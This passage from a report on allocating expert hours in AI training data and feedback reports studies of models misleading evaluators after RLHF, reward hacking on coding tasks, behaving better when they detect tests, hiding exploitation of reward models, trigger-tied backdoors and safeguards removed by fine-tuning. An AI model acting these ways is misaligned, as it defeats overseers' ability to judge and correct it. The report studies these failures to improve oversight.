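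The researchers attribute this to training a model to state things it still represents as false. After fine-tuning, the models gave the wrong answers when writing freely but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got somewhat different results, with subtle errors doing slightly more damage than obvious ones. Part of the difference may be because their grader counted absurd responses as incoherent instead of misaligned, and the models trained on obvious errors produced more absurd responses.

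Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then taught models one false fact at a time, using 12 news events. One dataset came from instructions to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other described a consistent world in which the fact was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment than the second for 11 of the 12 facts. Across the facts, models that still represented the truth more strongly after this training tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

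Content filters missed nearly all of the false-fact data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged between 76% and 99% of datasets with openly harmful medical or financial advice. A tool that examined the model's internal response to the data detected the falsehoods, but its results didn't show which of the two datasets would do more harm.

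A knowledgeable person with time to check could also notice the false statements. It is harder to predict how they will affect the model, and harder still when every statement is true. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2026 interview, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes training a model on innocuous personal facts, such as someone's favourite soup and composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the trained model began to identify as him. According to the interview's introduction, the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. A reviewer might have recognised Hitler by reading the facts together, but probably not by judging them one by one.

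No one has measured how often experts are wrong when they predict what a model will learn from a dataset. A simple study could measure this. Experts would read samples from pairs of datasets and predict which dataset in each pair would produce the more misaligned model. Researchers would then fine-tune a small model on each dataset to check the predictions.

### How often do people misjudge hard outputs?

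There are some measurements for outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about long stories, and ten students with Python experience judged programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one.

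| Task | Time allowed | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved answers more often after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the story, and to write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed other tests.

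Evaluators had three minutes for stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take around 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer Llama model with the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

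The critics didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, so the size of any effect from ordinary RLHF is unknown. Their criticism matters less for the error rates before RLHF, which still show that experienced readers with three minutes did little better than chance. If mistakes were random, a verdict wrong 40% of the time would carry only about 3% as much information as a reliable one. Persuasive wrong answers are a worse problem than random mistakes because they can fool most reviewers in the same way, and adding reviewers then only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Specialists with more time should do better, but they would judge far fewer outputs.

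### What outputs can hide

A model may also behave well only while people are looking. Christiano said that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour is hard to interpret. Anthropic researchers have trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models while hiding that it does so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy for testing ways to catch such behaviour, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

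Bad conduct tied to a rare trigger is hard to find in outputs, even when the model isn't deceptive. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 30,000 comparisons on different prompts have only a 3% chance of including it. An expert who reads the fine-tuning data may see the trigger and the bad response together, but reading all of the data is realistic only for a dataset of a few thousand examples.

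Dangerous knowledge can likewise stay hidden until further training removes a model's safeguards, as happened with O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models. Anyone who read the scientific papers in the training data could have seen what those models were learning.

| Failure | What a data reviewer can see | What an output reviewer can see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge behind refusals | The source documents, if a classifier finds them | Little, until someone removes the protection | O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks |
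| Bad conduct tied to a trigger | The examples, in a dataset small enough to read | Nothing, unless a prompt contains the trigger | Dubiński and colleagues' study, as summarised by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues |
| Sycophancy | A bias in preference labels, by counting many of them | Agreement with users who are wrong | Studies cited in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*; cause not settled |
| Reward hacking | Sometimes a flaw in the grader; the tasks may look normal | Cheating, if the reviewer checks the work | Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, on coding tasks |
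| Misconduct that spreads from bad advice | The bad advice, but not how far its effects will spread | Misconduct on unrelated questions | More than 40% misaligned responses in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* |
| Misconduct from false but harmless facts | The falsehoods, but not how much harm they will do | Misconduct on unrelated questions | 4% to over 60% misaligned answers in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' mathematics tests |
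| A harmful persona from true facts | Possibly a pattern, if someone reads the facts together | The persona, if a question brings it out | Evans's Hitler example, in Qureshi's interview |
| Persuasive wrong answers | Little, if the model learns them from feedback | Often missed when time is short | 31% to 59% wrong verdicts in Wen and colleagues' study; Chandna and colleagues dispute the role of RLHF |
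| Good behaviour only during tests | Unknown | Misleadingly good results | Christiano's warning, reported by Gibbs; the UK institute's replays |

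## How should a team divide 1,000 expert hours today?

Language models now do much of the routine labelling of training text and model outputs. A team with 1,000 expert hours should keep them for what machines do badly: deciding what counts as good behaviour, settling doubtful cases and checking the machines' work. Writing rules and checking labels might take 200 hours. The best split of the rest between corpus labels, comparisons and demonstrations depends on the project, and the team can estimate it with a small pilot.

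### What can a model label by itself?

In AI feedback, people write principles and a model applies them. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which TDWI (2026) describes in two phases. In the first, the model drafts a response, criticises it against the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten responses. In the second, the model writes pairs of responses, and a second model picks the one in each pair that follows the principles better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, as RLHF does with people's choices.

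The constitution mentioned earlier, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), sets out Anthropic's current principles. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. The company asked outside experts to comment on it and expects to consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions.

*Human or Synthetic* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference comparison costs \$1.30 and a machine-made one, including writing both responses, costs one to two cents. To compare the two kinds of data at equal cost, the study trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each, using SFT followed by DPO.

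With budgets of up to \$1,000, machine-made data gave better results than human data on both helpfulness and summarising. Human data overtook the best machine-made result on helpfulness only at \$13,000, enough for 10,000 comparisons, and only for two of the three models. It never caught up on summarising. At two minutes each, 10,000 comparisons would take 333 hours.

Training on a little human data could even make a model worse. A Qwen model won 41% of its summary comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human-labelled examples, and 42% after 6,000. Mixing human and machine-made data didn't help either. A Llama model trained on various mixtures won 52 to 56% of summary comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for machine-made data alone.

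These results come from existing human datasets, not from experts following a careful rule, and a language model chose the winners. The model that wrote the synthetic responses had also already been through SFT, and the comparison leaves out the resources that took. Still, adding a few hundred expert comparisons to many machine labels looks like a poor use of time.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

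It is more efficient to have experts correct the labels that a machine probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find them:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. If it strongly agrees with GPT-4o's choice, the label is probably right.
3. If it strongly disagrees, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data, and the software reverses it without asking anyone.
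4. People judge pairs from the group next to these, where the reward model disagrees mildly or sees little difference.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the machine labels that look safest. The cycle then starts again.

The team tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset of chat comparisons and on the Reddit summaries described earlier. The win rates below are against a model trained only with SFT, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the outputs.

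| | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels used, as a share of the full dataset | 6% | 7% |
| Reward model accuracy, GPT-4o labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model accuracy, with targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
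| Win rate, human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The method therefore saved 93 to 94% of the human labelling and still did slightly better than labelling everything by hand. For 30,000 pairs, experts would judge about 2,000, which would take 60 to 70 hours instead of 1,000. The doubtful pairs are probably harder than average, though, and at ten minutes each they would take 300 to 350 hours.

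The gain depended on human labels. When Xu and colleagues ran five rounds without them, accuracy on the chat data stayed at about 75%. Dividing the human labelling into rounds also helped, but very small batches brought no clear benefit, so they recommend about two rounds. That would suit a vendor that delivers labels weekly.

The saving may be smaller with real experts. Banerjee and colleagues note that annotators agreed with one another only 63% of the time in the original chat data. Xu and colleagues' final reward model matched 91.8% of the test labels, which would be surprising if those labels were equally inconsistent. Their labels were probably more consistent than the ones most teams collect.

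The method can also miss biases that GPT-4o and the reward model share, which matters for alignment. If GPT-4o consistently rates flattering answers higher, the reward model will learn to do the same, and because the two agree, the method won't send those pairs to an expert. Xu and colleagues have people check less than 0.1% of the data from the confident group, or fewer than 30 pairs out of 30,000. Checking 300 would take only ten hours.

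Other methods get more out of a small number of human labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a simple classifier learned from 500 labels and the language model's internal activity, then labelled the remaining pairs. Training on its labels worked as well as training on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) recommends using a small set of human labels to guide language models as they label a much larger set.

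### Turning expert judgement into a grader

A comparison records which answer an expert preferred but not why. A rubric records the reasons as a list of criteria, like the ones the laid-off copywriter wrote. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models by reinforcement learning. In one version, a language model checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

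$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that applies the formula correctly and uses the patient's details, but recommends the full 780 at once, earns 1.7 points and a reward of 0.32, even though the dose is more than five times the reference dose. An expert who reviewed the rubric could decide that a dangerous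 dose should score zero.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark, which worked better than adding up the weights. They used this version to compare training on criteria written by doctors, which come with OpenAI's HealthBench test of health conversations, with training on criteria written by a model. The scores are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

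| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The test uses rubrics, so it probably favours models trained on them. Even so, rubrics written by doctors did no better than those written by a model that had a good answer to work from. An expert could write the ideal answer and let a model draft the rubric from it. The team can then also use that answer as a demonstration.

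Experts may be more useful for listing mistakes to avoid. Leaving out the machine-written pitfalls did not change the score, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble anticipating the errors that matter most.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) needed very little expert time. They trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to reword questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewordings from 0 to 2 and explained each grade, which would take about eight hours at five minutes per rewording. The team turned the explanations into a four-part rubric and checked its scores against held-out expert grades before training.

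GRPO, the training method described earlier, learns from a prompt only when the responses to it receive different scores. This happened for 6.5% of prompts with a pass-or-fail reward and 44% with the new reward. Search results improved by up to 6%. The new reward also included an automatic measure of search quality, so these gains can't be credited to the experts' rubric alone.

### Where do developers use people now?

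*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the most detailed recent account of expert work. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. They wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the model's responses, and advised on the general approach. Outside specialists also reviewed OpenAI's written definitions of good and bad behaviour.

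OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so 12,000 randomly chosen messages would contain about one. The company therefore tested its new model on conversations chosen for their difficulty. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found that the new model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o. That review would take about 150 hours if each response took one clinician five minutes.

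Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, describes paid workers who choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to make models misbehave. Tests for chemical and biological risks were automated, and the company held no expert sessions because it judged Opus 5 no more dangerous than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions, compared with an average of 0.22 for experts.

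A virologist may therefore have few facts to teach such a model, but people still have to decide which facts its answers should include. Medicine has seen a similar change. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024, doctors could improve a model's HealthBench answers by editing them. By April 2025, newer models outscored doctors without such help. Although a language model graded the answers, a team should still check that its experts can improve on the model's drafts before paying for hundreds of demonstrations.

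### Rules and audit sets

Two kinds of expert work help with both training data and model outputs. The first is writing the rules. For example, a clear definition of flattery can guide a corpus classifier, a rubric and a model that compares responses.

To test a draft rule, two experts can apply it separately to the same 100 examples and then discuss the ones they disagree on. At five minutes an example, each round takes about 17 expert hours plus the discussion, so three rounds would take a little over 50.

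Experts will still disagree on some cases. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of responses. In HealthBench, doctors checked whether responses met specific written criteria, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, with rates from 19 to 30% across seven types of criteria. If experts disagree much more often than this, the rule probably needs rewriting.

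The second shared use is an audit set of expert-labelled examples that no model trains on. The team uses it to test every machine labeller. It should include both corpus documents and model outputs, because a labeller that handles one well may fail on the other.

Each example needs more than one expert's judgement. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two doctors judged the same items and agreed on 75.6% of them. After their disagreements were settled, the doctors scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the final labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. A labeller tested against only one of these doctors would have learned some of that doctor's quirks.

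The choice of experts affects the result too. The automatic grader in *ClinConsensus* (2026) scored 0.844 against one group of doctors and 0.808 against another, on the same 82,500 decisions. A reasonable target is for an automatic grader to agree with experts about as often as they agree with one another.

An audit set has to be large enough to detect a bad labeller. Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge on 50 comparisons per task. On summaries, the two human annotators agreed 60% of the time, but with so few examples the true rate could be from about 46 to 74%. With 400 examples and 80% agreement, the margin of error shrinks to about 4 percentage points either way. Two experts would need a combined 67 hours to each label all 400 examples at five minutes per example, and settling 100 disagreements at ten minutes each would take another 17 hours.

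That covers common cases. For rare failures, the team should choose examples deliberately and report the results separately. It should also add new examples from time to time, because repeatedly choosing whichever labeller scores best on the same set inflates the scores.

A good audit set can stay useful for years. HealthBench includes 60,896 grades by doctors, which would take about 1,000 hours at a minute each. *Does the Citation Matter* (2026) used them to check GPT-4.1 as a grader before having it judge 3,474 of Google's AI-written health summaries. GPT-4.1's agreement score was 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 OpenAI had reported.

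### How to divide the other hours

The team should keep moving hours to the work where the next one gains most. The split is right when the last hour gains equally everywhere, because moving an hour can't then help. A simple formula with diminishing returns is

$$\text{gain} = \sum_i a_i \ln\left(1 + \frac{h_i}{c_i}\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the number of hours spent on one kind of work. The gain has to use the same unit throughout, such as the fall in bad responses in percentage points. A larger $a_i$ makes the work more valuable, and a larger $c_i$ means that its returns diminish more slowly. The first $c_i$ hours gain $0.69a_i$, and the next $c_i$ hours gain only $0.41a_i$.

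The next hour of each kind of work gains about $a_i/(c_i+h_i)$. Setting this to the same number $\lambda$ everywhere gives

$$h_i = \frac{a_i}{\lambda} - c_i$$

In an invented example, corpus labels have $a=3$ and $c=50$, comparisons have $a=6$ and $c=200$, and demonstrations have $a=2$ and $c=50$. For the hours to add up to 1,000, $11/\lambda$ must equal 1,300, so $1/\lambda$ is about 118.

| Split | Corpus labels | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Gain |
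|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 305 | 509 | 186 | 16.6 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 16.1 |
| Comparisons only | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10.8 |

An equal split loses only about 3% of the gain, while spending all 1,000 hours on comparisons loses 35%. Rough estimates of the labels' value are good enough: if the team believed corpus labels were twice as valuable as they are, it would give them 507 hours and lose about 3.5%.

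If a team sets aside 200 hours for rules and an audit set, the best split of the remaining 800 is 250 for corpus labels, 400 for comparisons and 150 for demonstrations. Having fewer hours for labelling lowers the gain by 11%, but the team makes up this loss if better rules and checks make every label about an eighth more valuable.

### When comparisons need demonstrations first

The formula adds the gains from each kind of work as if they were independent. But in mathematics, comparisons did little to improve a model that had not trained on any demonstrations.

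Suppose demonstrations gain little by themselves, with $a=0.3$, but comparisons are useless until the team has spent 50 hours on demonstrations. According to the formula, the first hour of demonstrations gains 0.006, less than the last hour of either other kind of work. The formula therefore assigns 367 hours to corpus labels, 633 to comparisons and none to demonstrations. The comparison hours are wasted, so the true gain is 6.4. It would be 14.8 with 50 hours of demonstrations, 350 of corpus labels and 600 of comparisons.

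Moving a single hour to demonstrations would not have revealed this, because the benefit appears only after 50 hours have been moved. The team has to evaluate whole plans, including one that meets the minimum and one that spends no time on comparisons.

If corpus labels and comparisons prevent the same insults, using both helps less than the formula predicts. A team can also reuse corpus labels for later models, so they may be worth more than their benefit to a single project.

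### Three developers

The table applies the formula to three teams, each with 800 hours left after rules and audits. The values of $a$ are again invented, and the values of $c$ are unchanged.

| Team | Values of $a$: corpus labels, comparisons, demonstrations | Corpus labels | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 3, 6, 2 | 250 hours | 400 hours | 150 hours |
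| Starting from an open-weight model | 0, 6, 2 | 0 hours | 588 hours | 212 hours |
| Mainly worried about dangerous knowledge | 8, 2, 1 | 750 hours | 0 hours | 50 hours |

A team **training from scratch** can use all three kinds of work. To estimate the value of corpus labels, it could train one classifier on 600 expert-labelled documents (50 hours of labelling) and another on 1,800 (150 hours), which can include the first 600. It would then pretrain three small models, one on the original corpus and one on each classifier's filtered or tagged version, and give all three the same post-training.

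If 50 hours of labels reduced bad responses by 2.1 percentage points and 150 hours reduced them by 4.2, then $a=3$ and $c=50$. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance, so the team would need repeated runs and several thousand test prompts. A machine that had passed the audit could grade the responses. The same approach works for comparisons and demonstrations, and the team can reuse all the pilot's labels for the final model.

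If a team starts from an open-weight model, someone else has already chosen the pretraining text, so labelling it is useful only if the team plans to continue pretraining. The experts should still read a sample of any fine-tuning data, since a small share of bad examples can undo other training.

A small pilot can show whether this team needs demonstrations. The model writes four answers to each of 100 difficult prompts, and experts read all 400 in about 13 hours. If most prompts get at least one good answer, comparisons can make good answers more common. If few do, the experts should write demonstrations first. The team can then train on 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 comparisons to see how quickly the gains shrink. It should also try RLTHF's method of choosing pairs, which could save several hundred hours.

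A team **mainly worried about dangerous knowledge** should measure the gain from expert labels after an attack, because comparisons can teach a model to refuse but fine-tuning can remove the refusals. It could pretrain small models on text filtered by different classifiers, one trained on machine labels and others on 500, 2,000 and 5,000 expert labels. It would then fine-tune each model on relevant papers and record how much training it takes to restore the knowledge. It should also test the models on neighbouring subjects, because a filter that removes ordinary biology may do more harm than good.

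Missed documents matter most here, so some of the 750 hours may be better spent looking for dangerous text that the classifier failed to flag. An expert's verdict on whether a text contains a workable route to a weapon can help train a corpus filter, and it can also help train classifiers that check for dangerous content while people use a model, like those Anthropic uses to protect Opus 5.

If this team starts from an open-weight model, it can't filter the text the model has already learned from. It would have to choose a model whose developer filtered that text, or keep the weights private and rely on classifiers and refusals.

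### An experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have compared spending the same number of human hours on pretraining labels and on judging outputs. The ProcBERT study described earlier came closest. Wang and colleagues also list studies that compare fine-tuning with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

The fair test suggested earlier could fit within 1,000 expert hours. It would use models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, in four groups:

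| Group | Hours judging corpus text | Hours comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 200 | 0 |
| Outputs | 0 | 200 |
| Split | 100 | 100 |
| Machines only | 0 | 0 |

In every group, a language model would label both the corpus and the outputs, using the same written rules. Experts would correct or replace some of its labels in the places the table shows. Every model would then have had some filtering and some feedback, so any difference between groups would come from where the experts worked. Experts from a single pool would do both jobs in random order, so that no group got better judges. The researchers would count all the time spent, including training and discarded labels.

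The split group could reuse half of the corpus group's labels, but it would need new comparisons because its model would write different responses. Labelling would therefore take 500 hours. Each group would train three models from different random starting points, since a single run could perform better by luck.

The rules should cover at least three failures: one kind of dangerous knowledge or a harmless stand-in for it, one kind of abuse, and something subtle such as hiding a mistake. A test with only one failure could favour whichever stage suits that failure.

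Experts who hadn't worked on the labels would judge the final responses without knowing which group they came from. They would need about 1,350 responses per group to reliably detect a fall in bad responses from 10% to 7%. Judging all four groups would take 180 hours at two minutes per response. The other 320 hours would cover writing the rules, building an audit set and retesting the models after harmless and harmful fine-tuning.

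The outputs group and the machines-only group could share pretrained models, so the study would need nine pretraining runs. Each would take about 700 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at typical efficiency. Together, the nine runs would use less than a third of the computing that Tice and colleagues needed for one full run of their 6.9-billion-parameter model.
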